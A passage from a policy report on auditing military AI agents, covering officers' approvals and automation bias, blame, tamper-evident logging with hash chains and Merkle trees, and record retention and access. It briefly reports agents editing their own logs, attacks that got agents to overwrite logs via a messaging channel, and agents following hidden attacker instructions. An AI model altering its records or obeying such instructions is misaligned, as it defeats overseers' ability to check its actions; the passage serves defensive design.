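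Engineers can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable outputs even at temperatures above 0, if the user fixes the seed (the number that starts the random choices). The average slowdown was about 34%, which a headquarters might accept for agents that recommend targets or troop movements. But a repeatable recommendation can still depend on the exact wording of the input, so engineers should also replay the decision with slightly different wording.

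### What an approval proves

The approval in D-417 proves that somebody using the watch officer's account clicked a button at 03:54:31. Software can record more about what happened before the click, although each measure has an innocent or misleading explanation:

| Record | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Time on screen** | A very short time suggests that the officer did not read the item | The officer already knew the case, or left the item open while doing something else |
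| **Material opened** | The officer had access to a particular fact, such as the 19:40 update | The officer opened the page without reading it, or heard the fact by radio |
| **Alternatives viewed** | The officer could compare B Company with the engineer platoon | The officer opened the list out of habit |
| **Rate of rejection** | Some rejections suggest that approval was not automatic | A low rate may mean that the agent is usually right |

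The measures provide stronger evidence together. In D-417, the officer spent 21 seconds with the details panel closed. This is good evidence that the officer relied on the summary, unless the officer had seen the unit's status elsewhere. It would be weaker evidence if the access log showed that the officer had spent ten minutes on the attack timetable just beforehand.

The rejection rate has to be compared with outside evidence because, as Richard and colleagues observe, approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. A headquarters could insert some wrong recommendations during an exercise and count how many the officers catch. If they catch nearly all of them, a high approval rate in operations is less worrying. It could also ask officers for a provisional choice before showing them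 the agent's recommendation. That would be better evidence of independent judgement, but it takes time and would make little sense for minor decisions.

Officers who know that the software times them may learn to leave a page open for a minute so that they appear to have read it. Keeping these records also involves monitoring staff closely, which raises privacy questions.

### Deference to automated advice

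Experiments suggest that an approval does not always reflect an independent check. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed about 3%. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

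Trained officers may do better than students. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little knowledge tended to defer to it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice. Showing them the agent's reasoning may not help either. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, partly because they made the advice seem more plausible.

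The best-known military allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that suggests people as targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He relied on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to his report, staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

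The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because staff under pressure can skip an examination that a directive requires. No public log shows how often that happened.

The records in the table would do much to settle the dispute. Twenty seconds on an approval screen would prove little if an analyst had already spent an hour on the person's file in another program, and the access log for that file would show whether anyone had. The record of rejections would also help. At the reported error rate, an officer who reviewed 50 targets in a day should expect about five mistakes. If the officer rejected none for weeks, it would be hard to believe that anyone was examining the targets independently.

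### Who gets the blame

Detailed records of approvals may push blame onto the last person in the chain. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The file for D-417 includes the watch officer's name, click and 21 seconds, but not the people who bought the agent, designed a screen that didn't show the age of the data, or decided that one officer could handle the workload. An inquiry that starts from the file could easily find the officer careless without examining those earlier decisions.

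Nicholas Carroll (2026), in an essay for the Australian defence website The Forge, describes how responsibility can become unclear when an operator under time pressure trusts a confident but wrong system. The developer, the operator and the commander all contributed to the result, and a human may be "in the loop" on paper without exercising real oversight. If so, a record of the operator's approval might satisfy a legal requirement for human control while leaving the operator to answer for a decision they hardly made.

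The same records can also expose the commanders who set the pace. Suppose the agent sent 170 proposals to one watch officer in an hour, leaving about 21 seconds for each. If every other officer on that shift also approved items in about 20 seconds, one officer's carelessness is unlikely to explain the quick approvals. Richard and colleagues make the related point that the system's output determines how many items an officer must review, regardless of how many the staff can handle. Without the timings, a commander could claim that officers had all the time they needed.

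Both arguments are plausible, and which one applies depends largely on the choice of records. An inquiry that has only approval times is more likely to blame the officer. To judge the commander fairly as well, it needs records of how long the queue was, how many officers were on shift, any orders about speed, and any requests for more staff or a slower rate. Some of those orders will be spoken, and the commander may influence what the headquarters logs.

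An audit log would not show whether a decision was justified. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that tracing an output back to its data is necessary but not enough for military accountability, because "data citation is not moral reasoning". For a strike, the log could show that the commander had seen the estimate of civilian casualties, but not why the commander thought them acceptable. A short written reason at the time of approval would help, provided the software does not fill it in and the commander has time to write it.

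## How can the records be protected from alteration?

The watch officer's click, the 21 seconds before it and any written reason are useful as evidence only if nobody has changed them since. In D-417, at least one person, the officer responsible for the unit status database, would have a motive to alter the records. The commander postponed the attack at 23:30, but the database was out of date until 04:20. If that officer could change the recorded time of the correction to 23:40, and change the reply saved in entry 6 to match, the log would falsely show that the agent received the right status and ignored it.

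A tamper-resistant log is hard to change or delete, while a tamper-evident log lets a reader detect changes afterwards, even if they were easy to make. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) argues that resistance may be impossible when insiders can subvert the logging system, so designers should guarantee detection. A headquarters needs some of both, because detecting that someone deleted an entry does not recover the information in it.

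### Who might change a record

The right protection depends on who might want to alter the log and what that person or program can reach:

| Who | What they could do to the log of D-417 | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent** | Overwrite the file that lists its own tool calls | Storage that the agent's account cannot reach |
| **An intruder** | Take over the agent's server and delete the traces of the break-in | Copies that leave the server within seconds |
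| **An administrator** | Use legitimate access to edit entry 6 | A second person's approval, and hashes held by an outsider |
| **A contractor** | Hide a fault in a log that it hosts, or supply an update that stops recording the agent's memory | A government-held copy, and separate records from the database |
| **A commander** | Order the staff to delete or "correct" the log | Witnesses outside the chain of command |

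An agent could alter the records without a motive for doing so. It might follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a document, or delete old logs because the disk is full. OpenAI's agents have already edited logs inside their own working environments.

Records are harder to protect from a commander than from an administrator, because most technical protections depend on staff who follow procedure, and the commander can order them not to. Requiring two administrators to approve a deletion stops one dishonest administrator, but it does little if both report to the person who wants the entry deleted.

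### Separate and write-once storage

The most basic protection is to move each entry off the agent's machine as soon as the software makes it. A second computer accepts new entries but gives the sender no command to change or delete old ones (append-only storage). An intruder who takes over the agent's server at 04:00 can then stop new entries or send false ones, but cannot alter the database reply that the second computer stored at 03:51. If the software instead sends its entries in batches every five minutes, the intruder can alter up to five minutes of them.

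Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. The basic control applies at all three of NIST's risk levels. According to STIGViewer, a website that reproduces the catalogue, AU-9 also covers log settings. This is sensible because an administrator could switch off the recording of agent memory without altering any existing entry.

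Stronger versions of the control apply only to some systems. According to Open Security Architecture, which also reproduces the catalogue, NIST's baseline for high-risk systems adds physically separate storage and cryptographic protection. For systems at moderate risk and above, only a chosen subset of privileged users may manage the logging. No baseline includes write-once media or dual authorisation, so organisations must choose to add them. Instruction 1253 has its own baselines for national security systems, and these may differ from NIST's.

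STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* explains that separate storage is meant to prevent someone who compromises the audited system from also compromising its records. Running the archive on a different operating system also makes it less likely that one software flaw will expose both machines.

Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve an action before the system carries it out. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* notes that organisations can require it for moving records, deleting them or both, and can set different rules for different kinds of record. An administrator who wanted to remove entry 6 would have to persuade a colleague, who might refuse or report the request.

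Write-once media are discs that a drive can record but not overwrite. According to myctrl.tools, NIST excludes media with a write-protection switch, such as some tapes and USB drives, because someone can turn the protection off. But a person with access to the archive could destroy a write-once disc, or record an altered log on a new one and copy the label. Write-once discs also make lawful deletion awkward. Companies sell "write only" hardware appliances for the same purpose, but Crosby and Wallach point out that the security of these appliances depends on their working correctly.

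A one-way network link, or data diode, lets data travel to the archive but not back. It is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the agent's end and only a receiver at the archive's end. An intruder on the agent's network can still send junk data through it, but cannot log in to the archive or see whether an attack has worked.

With a one-way link, however, the archive cannot confirm to the sender that an entry has arrived. The sender usually has to transmit everything more than once and number the entries so that the archive can detect a loss. This also complicates the earlier proposal to withhold an agent's recommendations whenever logging fails, because the agent's platform cannot tell whether the archive is still saving entries. The archive's staff would need another way to report a failure.

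### Hash chains

Separate storage does not help if the person who wants to change the log runs the archive. A hash chain can expose such a change to anyone who has kept one short value from earlier. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \parallel e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is entry number $n$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\parallel$ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. If the database officer changes entry 6 of D-417, $h_6$ through $h_{12}$ all change. An investigator who wrote down $h_{12}$ at 06:00 and recomputes the chain a week later will get a different value.

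Writing down the value is essential because an administrator who can rewrite the log can also recompute those seven hashes in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent. The chain protects against this administrator only if at least one hash is kept where the administrator cannot change it.

Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an old entry leads to the latest hash, an auditor has to go through every link after it. Crosby and Wallach estimate that checking a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million might require 800 MB of data, which is half the chain, or 40 million hashes of 20 bytes each.

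### A tree of eight records

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing step until one hash is left, called the root. The root depends on every entry, like the last hash in a chain.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. To join two numbers, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The starting numbers stand for the hashes of the first eight entries of D-417 and are arbitrary:

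| Level | Original log | After a change to entry 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 83, 07, 61, 28, 90, 34 | 12, 45, 83, 07, 61, **73**, 90, 34 |
| Pairs | 51, 98, 79, 08 | 51, 98, **94**, 08 |
| Groups of four | 39, 93 | 39, **38** |
| Root | 68 | **83** |

An auditor who saved the root, 68, now wants proof that entry 6 belongs to the log. The archive sends the entry and three hashes: 61 for entry 5, 08 for entries 7 and 8 together, and 39 for entries 1 to 4 together. The auditor then takes these steps:

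1. Hash entry 6, which gives 28.
2. Join 61 and 28, which gives 79.
3. Join 79 and 08, which gives 93.
4. Join 39 and 93, which gives 68, the saved root.

This is called an inclusion proof, or a membership proof in Crosby and Wallach's terms. The auditor reads only one of the eight entries, which is useful when the others are classified, as long as the software added secret random data to each entry before hashing it.

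If the database officer changes "19:40" to "23:40" in entry 6, the entry's hash becomes 73, and the same steps give 94, 38 and 83. The auditor sees that 83 does not match 68. With the toy rule, the officer could cheat by sending 56 in place of 61, which makes the result 68 again. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

The proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles. A log of 80 million entries needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes if each hash takes 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of about 3 KB for a log of that size, compared with the 800 MB for a chain. It added 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures. At April's rate of 180,000 agent sessions a week, and assuming 50 entries per session, GenAI.mil would generate about 15 entries per second,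 so the computing needed to build the tree is a weak reason not to have one.

An auditor also needs to know that the archive has only added entries, not rewritten old ones. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, which was 39, and now receives 68 as the root for eight. As a consistency proof, the archive sends 93, the hash for entries 5 to 8. Joining 39 and 93 gives 68, so the longer log still begins with the same four entries. This check catches an archive that goes back to an earlier point, drops the later entries and continues with different ones. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old entries while proving that nobody removed the wrong ones.

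The method is in wide civilian use. Nordberg notes in *Auditable logs?* (2014) that Certificate Transparency uses these trees. Its public logs record the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and outsiders search them for certificates that nobody should have issued. Anyone can save a root from a public log, but a targeting agent's log would be secret.

### Witnesses for a classified log

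The people who run an archive can change an entry without risk if they know that nobody will check it. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible and that every root reaches some auditor. Such an auditor can act as an outside witness who receives each new root, checks that it is consistent with the last one, and keeps it, without having to read the log.

The Pentagon's inspector general is an obvious candidate to keep the roots. The office has staff with security clearances and works outside the operational chain of command, although a president can dismiss the inspector general. GAO would be more independent of the Pentagon because it works for Congress. In a coalition, an ally could keep the roots, and might want to if its own soldiers had acted on the agent's advice. Another command in the same service would be the easiest to arrange but the least independent.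 No armed force appears to have said publicly that it uses such witnesses for its agents' logs.

A root reveals practically nothing about the entries, but the time it is issued might reveal activity. If the archive issued a root after every thousand entries, a burst of roots at 03:00 would suggest that an operation was under way. The archive should issue roots at fixed intervals and conceal the number of entries. Security officials would also have to approve sending even a 32-byte root from a classified network to a less secret one, and one-way links between such networks normally carry data into the classified one.

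A slower method might be easier to approve. Once a day, an officer could print the root and have the inspector general's office sign for it, much as the laboratory in Dahlgren signed for the Vincennes tapes. But a dishonest administrator would have up to a day to rewrite new entries before the next printout.

Several witnesses are better than one if they compare the roots they receive. If they don't, the archive could keep two versions of the log, each consistent over time, and show one to the inspector general and the other to the ally. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors pass the roots to one another. Surapani and colleagues describe a related system, BlockA2A, which anchors agents' records in a ledger so that several organisations can verify them without depending on a single custodian. The organisations would still have to work out which of their entries belong to the same decision.

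### Sealing a log without a connection

Witnesses cannot protect new entries while a unit is offline. In the earlier example, B Company's vehicle recorded entries 213 to 259 while its radio link was down. An enemy who captured the vehicle, or a crew member who regretted an action, could rewrite those entries before headquarters received any of them.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a defence in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a logging scheme based on a similar idea the following year. The vehicle computes a tag for each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

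$$t_n = \mathrm{MAC}(K_n, h_n), \qquad K_{n+1} = H(K_n)$$

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only someone with the key can compute. In this simplified version, $h_n$ is the latest hash in the vehicle's chain. Anyone with $K_{213}$ can work out $K_{214}$, but nobody can work backwards from $K_{214}$ to $K_{213}$. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure. For B Company, the procedure would be:

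1. Before the vehicle leaves, the inspector general's office creates the first key, loads it into the vehicle and keeps a copy.
2. The vehicle tags each entry, computes the next key and erases the current one.
3. When the link returns, headquarters receives the entries and their tags, and adds the latest hash to its own tree.
4. The inspector general's office recomputes every key and checks the tags.

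If an enemy captures the vehicle just after entry 240, the only key on board is $K_{241}$. The enemy can use it to forge later entries but cannot produce valid tags for altered versions of earlier ones. Crosby and Wallach call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity.

The scheme has practical weaknesses. The enemy could delete entries 231 to 240 and present a log that ends correctly at 230. A short radio message with the latest entry number would expose the deletion, if the vehicle managed to send one. Anyone with the first key can forge the whole log, so headquarters should not keep it. Versions with digital signatures avoid that problem because the checker needs only a public key. The vehicle must also erase its old keys completely, but some storage chips keep copies of data after software has deleted it.

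A security chip can help protect the log by holding a signing key that the vehicle's other software cannot read, and by signing each hash together with a counter that only goes up. If the log ends at entry 230 but the counter has reached 240, ten entries are missing. However, Crosby and Wallach point out that such designs depend on protecting the hardware from an attacker with complete physical access, which an enemy who captured the vehicle would have.

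The chip also signs whatever the software gives it. Surapani and colleagues say that one can prove the holder of a key made a signature, but not that a person understood and intended the result. In D-417, the watch officer's signature would not show that the officer knew B Company was the attack's only screen.

### What current agent software does

Little public information exists about how military agents protect their logs, but some popular civilian agents protect theirs badly. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and can install third-party extensions. They found that most agents of this kind write their logs to a simple JSON text file, which a malicious tool or extension can overwrite.

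In the log-tampering test, the attacker had no direct access to the computer and could communicate with the agent only through a messaging channel. The attack succeeded within the allowed three attempts against three of the four agents, including IronClaw, whose developers prioritized security, and NemoClaw, which runs another agent inside a restricted container. Only Nanobot, a deliberately small program, resisted it.

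The researchers judged the results using a monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, rather than the agents' own logs. The monitor recorded events as they happened, because an agent's later actions might undo the effects of earlier ones. A headquarters could use the same method for its audit log. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the program that runs the agent should have permission to write to the log, and that the storage should be append-only or tamper-evident. Linux already has a setting that makes a file append-only.

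These results may not carry over to Maven or GenAI.mil, because the study mostly used recommended default settings and excluded hosted agents, whose operators control the environment more tightly. But the results show that a buyer cannot assume an agent's log is safe just because the product is popular or its developers emphasise security.

NIST does not yet have a specific answer for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to link those actions to a human's authorisation. Surapani and colleagues cite this document when they say that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) identifies audit-trail integrity as a gap. That is their interpretation, but a fair one, because NIST would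 be unlikely to ask if it had a settled answer.

The project is still at an early stage and covers agents inside ordinary organisations, with office work, cybersecurity and software development as possible examples. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the original paper had "AI") reports that the centre has released a summary of the public's comments but still has to draft a project description. NIST has not filled the gap through its main catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). A minor release in August 2025 added three controls and revised another, but none of these was in the audit family.

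### Missing and false entries

Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect an entry only after the log has received it. They cannot show that the software logged every event, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious source could insert garbage. If OpenAI had put all its agents' transcripts into a Merkle tree, the tree would have preserved the false commands in them. A valid proof might have made investigators more likely to believe those commands.

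Sequence numbers expose gaps in the agent platform's log, as they do on B Company's vehicle, but only for events that the logging software has numbered. If an agent searches the database by a route that bypasses the software, the search never gets a number, so its absence leaves no gap.

A heartbeat is a short entry that the logging software sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, such as "running, last entry 57" every ten seconds. Without heartbeats, an investigator who found no log entries between 03:57 and 04:20 could not tell whether the agent had been idle or the logging had failed. If the heartbeats also stopped at 03:57, something was wrong with the logging, the machine or the link, and staff could have started investigating within a minute. But an intruder who controlled the logging software could keep sending heartbeats while leaving out everything else.

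A stronger check is to compare the agent platform's log with the database's own list of queries, because someone would have to alter both to hide a search. This works best when the two systems have different administrators, because a contractor that runs both could alter both records.

The comparison also requires the database to identify who is searching. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that people often let agents use their accounts, which allows the agents to impersonate them. If the watch officer did this, the database would list both the officer's and the agent's searches under the officer's name. Each agent should therefore have its own identity. The post adds that logs often contain unprotected keys and access tokens. Someone who can read such a log might use a key from it to create genuine-looking entries in another system under the agent's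 name.

Some entries cannot be checked against another system. In D-417, the search and the reply can be checked against the database, and the order against B Company's radio. But the agent's memory note and its list of options existed only on the agent platform. If the platform recorded either of them wrongly, comparing it with other systems' logs would not reveal the error.

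## How long should the records be kept, and who may read them?

Hashes and outside witnesses could show that nobody altered D-417's log, but they would not help if the headquarters lawfully deleted the log before anyone asked for it.

The best-known American rule on keeping logs was memorandum M-21-31, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in August 2021. It required agencies to keep security logs for 30 months, 12 in active storage and 18 in cold storage, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. OMB's director, Vought (2026), rescinded it on May 22, 2026, in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, writing that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had not been feasible or cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, both counted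 from the logs' creation. Analysts can run detection software on searchable logs at once, but they may first have to move retrievable logs out of an archive.

The new memorandum is not quite consistent about the six months, because it also grades each system's logging from level 0 to level 4, and level 3 requires only three months of searchable logs. Level 3 is the highest level with a deadline, which is 320 days after the release of a technical guide. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* dates that release to August 2026, so agencies have until the middle of 2027.

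Neither memorandum covers national security systems, which probably include Maven and Agent Network. In January 2022 the White House's *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community*, known as NSM-8, ordered an equivalent for those systems. The Committee on National Security Systems was supposed to write it from recommendations that had to include retention periods, according to Splunk's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8*. No retention period for these systems appears to be public.

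NSM-8 is also no longer in force, because the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) rescinded it on June 12. The policy made NIST's standards the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The committee had 90 days to review its old policies and has another 90, until about December 9, to withdraw or harmonise them. NIST's retention control, AU-11, doesn't specify a length of time. TAMU-CC's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*, a Texas university's version of the control, states that organisations keep audit records until they no longer need them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes. A classified targeting system may therefore have no fixed public retention period.

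### Permission to destroy

An OMB memorandum can require an agency to keep records, but only a schedule approved by the National Archives can authorise the agency to destroy them (National Archives' *Federal Records Management*). The Archives set its 30-month retention period for security logs to support OMB's M-21-31, and agencies may apply the same schedule to national security systems or submit their own (National Archives' *Transmittal No. 33 General Records Schedule 3.2*).

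The schedule for the secretary of defense's own offices, WHS's *1600 Series General IT Management* (2026), was current on July 7. The services and combatant commands have separate schedules, but this one gives an idea of the range:

| Kind of record | When the office destroys it |
|---|---|
| Full packet capture (a copy of everything crossing a network) | After 72 hours |
| Security event logs | 30 months after the end of the month |
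| Access records, ordinary systems | When business use ceases |
| Access records, highly sensitive systems | 6 years after the account closes or the password changes |
| Most employees' email | After 10 years |
| Senior officials' email | Never; it goes to the National Archives after 25 years |

The 30-month entry still covers "logs required by OMB Memo M-21-31", six weeks after OMB rescinded that memorandum, so it is no longer clear which logs the entry applies to.

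An agent's trace is also hard to classify. It resembles a security log because it lists events, and an access record because it shows who opened what. But it also contains the substance of the work, and WHS says a system's data or content needs a separate schedule. If nobody has obtained one, the unit probably has no authority to destroy its traces. An engineer who deletes them after a week, as is common in debugging, might then be breaking federal records law without knowing it.

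Under these categories, records of the same decision could be kept for different lengths of time. If the watch officer in D-417 had emailed the recommendation to a colleague, the email would be kept for ten years, but the database reply behind the recommendation might be kept for only 30 months. Secure intelligence facilities may keep their audit trails longer. Fort Meade Alliance's *Records Retention Requirements* (2024), an unofficial handout, gives five years.

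### How long inquiries take

The Pentagon released its report on the 2015 Kunduz strike after almost seven months, well within all of these periods except the 72 hours. Claims and court cases take much longer. The United States and Iran settled the case over Flight 655 in February 1996, more than seven years after the Vincennes shot it down. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered an airstrike near Kunduz that killed many civilians, and the European Court of Human Rights did not rule on Germany's investigation until February 2021. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes.

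The Minab school strike took place on February 28, 2026. If the logs of the systems involved followed the retention periods for ordinary federal systems, any packet captures would have been gone by March 3, eight days before the New York Times reported the military's preliminary findings. The new one-year minimum would end in February 2027 and the older 30-month period at the end of August 2028, and a claim by the families could easily last longer than either.

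A legal hold is an order to stop the normal deletion of records that may matter to a lawsuit or inquiry. A hold would preserve the Minab records if someone has issued one and it covers every system involved, including those run by contractors and allies. But someone has to suspect a problem before the deletion date. If villagers report a strike two years later, once they can travel safely, the records may already have been deleted.

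### What storage costs

Suppose a command runs 10,000 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, and each action adds 20 kilobytes of text to the log:

$$10{,}000 \times 500 \times 20\ \text{KB} = 100\ \text{GB per day}$$

Over thirty months, or about 913 days, the archive would grow to about 91 terabytes, which fits on four 30-terabyte hard drives. This estimate is generous by today's standards, since the GenAI.mil portal would have produced about 26 GB a day in April if each of its sessions had involved 50 actions of this size.

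Complete model inputs take far more space, because at each step the software typically sends the model the whole run so far. In a run of 50 actions, the first input would be 20 KB and the last 1,000 KB. Together they come to

$$20 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 25{,}500\ \text{KB}$$

although the run contains only 1,000 KB of different text. Images have a similar effect, even if only one action in a hundred opens a 50-megabyte picture:

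| What the command stores | Per day | Over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Text of each action | 0.1 TB | 91 TB |
| Complete model input at each action | 2.55 TB | about 2,330 TB |
| Text of each action, plus images | 2.6 TB | about 2,370 TB |

Storing each piece of text once and logging only pointers to it would shrink the figure in the second row almost to that in the first. Pointers also work for images, as long as the imagery archive keeps each image for as long as the log keeps its pointer. A second copy at another site doubles every figure, and classified storage costs more than ordinary storage, but cost is still a poor reason to delete the text within 30 months.

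### Tiers and samples

Tiered retention means keeping different records for different periods, or moving older ones to cheaper and slower storage. Federal rules already do this by volume, with 30 months for logs and 72 hours for packet capture, as Nextgov's *Experts Question Value of Federal Cybersecurity Data Capture Mandate* (2023) reported. Volume is a bad guide to the value of an agent's records, because the bulky item may be the image that misled it. A headquarters might do better with periods like these:

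- It keeps approvals, orders, permission checks and hashes for as long as the operation's other orders, since they take up little space.
- It keeps the text that the agent read and wrote searchable for a year, then archives it for at least ten.
- It keeps images and large database replies for as long as a surviving log entry refers to them.
- It deletes engineering data, such as server load, after a few months unless a legal hold applies.

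Sampling saves more space but is much riskier. If the software keeps one run in ten at random, it has a 10% chance of keeping the run behind a bad decision. If the decision depended on three runs and the software samples each separately, the chance of keeping all three is only 0.1%. If it uses the number shared by a decision's runs to keep or discard them together, the chance is 10%, which is still far too low for an inquiry.

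Some systems wait until a run ends and keep it if it reported an error. D-417 would not have met this condition, because every step in it worked as designed. A rule to keep every run that led to an order would have preserved D-417. But suppose an agent reads a report that a building has become a clinic, dismisses the report as unreliable and proposes nothing. If another unit strikes the building a month later, the software will already have deleted the run, because no order followed from it. If space runs short, it is safer to keep every run for the first year or two and delete some only after that, when more of the consequences are known.

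### Why a log can be more secret than its sources

An enemy who stole the attack order in D-417 would learn when and where the attack was due. An enemy who stole the log would also learn which company screened the flank, when the guard left Route Amber, which options the agent ranked lower, how stale the unit database was and how quickly the watch officer approved proposals. The last two details would remain useful long after the attack. In the launcher case, the search queries would reveal what the analyst was looking for and how old the best available image was.

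An agent can also write down information that none of its sources contains. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example that Garrett Lee of Broadcom gave at a conference in November 2026. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness data and deployment information. Someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the answer is a list of the force's weak points. Lee sells security software, but his reasoning is sound. Software that gave the answer the highest classification among its sources could mark it too low.

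Marking the whole log top secret would be simple, but it would keep out many of the people who need to read it. The Pentagon already struggles with classification done by hand. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 5 memo that orders a small trial, within six months, of ACME, an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. In an August notice, the Air Force complained of frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

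A tool of this kind could label log entries as agents produce them, faster than any human official could. Josh Wallin of CNAS thinks automation could reduce both over- and under-classification, but warns that it could also make mistakes faster. He adds that an adversary can piece together a secret from declassified items that are harmless individually. A reviewer who releases D-417 one entry at a time could therefore reveal the plan without releasing a secret entry. ACME's labels would also be AI outputs that someone may later need to review.

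Under the need-to-know principle, a person may read a secret only if they have a security clearance and their work requires it. Access to the log can follow the same principle entry by entry, so that an engineer investigating a database fault sees entries 5 and 6 of D-417 but not the order. Vought's highest level of logging includes "just in time" access, which gives a reader permission only when a task requires it. The system should also record each time someone reads the log, since a person browsing old decisions for no stated reason may be preparing a leak.

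Storing the logs in several places limits what one thief can take, and Vought allows it provided that an agency's main security centre can reach all of them. But separate storage may slow an inquiry. A former security chief of the Department of Homeland Security says that many agencies still have "fragmented logging" and tools that do not work together, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*.

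Limits on retention and access also protect staff. The log records the watch officer's every click, and a user who asks an agent to draft a performance review puts a colleague's personal details into the trace. Commanders might also rank officers by approval speed, which would reward hasty approvals. A headquarters can replace names with codes and leave the key with the inspector general, who would identify a person only for a formal inquiry. In a small watch team, though, anyone with the shift roster could still work out most of the names.

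### Deleting an entry without breaking the proof

An archive can delete an entry from a tamper-evident log without making it look like tampering if it keeps the entry's hash. The proof needs only the hash. In the eight-entry toy tree, the archive can erase entry 6 and keep its hash, 28. Joining 61 and 28 still gives 79, and the root is still 68, so an auditor can check the other seven entries as before.

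The archive should also erase the secret random value hashed with entry 6, since anyone who had it could test guesses at the entry's contents.

Records are harder to delete from backups and write-once discs, because nobody can easily find or overwrite every copy. One solution is to encrypt each entry with its own key before storing it. Destroying the key then makes every copy unreadable. The keys must not be stored on the same discs. This method makes malicious deletion just as easy, so two people should have to approve each deletion. A new log entry should record the date, the approvers and the schedule that allowed the deletion, because an investigator could not otherwise tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

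### Who wants to read it

| Who | What they would use the log for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Commanders** | To correct a fault during the operation | They may be the subject of the inquiry |
| **Inspectors general** | To check whether staff followed the rules | The secretary of defense can block some inquiries |
| **Congress** | To judge whether a policy works | Each additional reader could leak |
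| **Courts** | To decide what a person knew | A defendant must be able to challenge the evidence |
| **Allies** | To explain their part in a joint decision | Their networks may be less secure |
| **Victims** | To learn why a strike happened and claim compensation | They have no clearance |
| **The model's developer** | To find and fix a fault | It may be hiding its own mistake |

The clearest American rules on access to logs deal with break-ins. Vought requires civilian agencies to give logs on request to the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency after a known or suspected compromise. NSM-8 called for similar access for named people or particular roles at the National Security Agency, and the committee must now decide which of the resulting requirements to keep. These rules don't apply when an agent makes a bad recommendation without having been hacked, so overseers must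 rely on their general powers to examine it.

Inspectors general have fairly strong rights to read the records. Congress created them in 1978 to be independent, and OMB (2021) reminded agency leaders of their duty to cooperate with inspectors general. The Pentagon's inspector general is a partial exception. The law lets the secretary of defense stop an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, provided that the secretary reports this to Congress. Logs from a targeting agent would often contain both, so the secretary could stop an inquiry that needs them.

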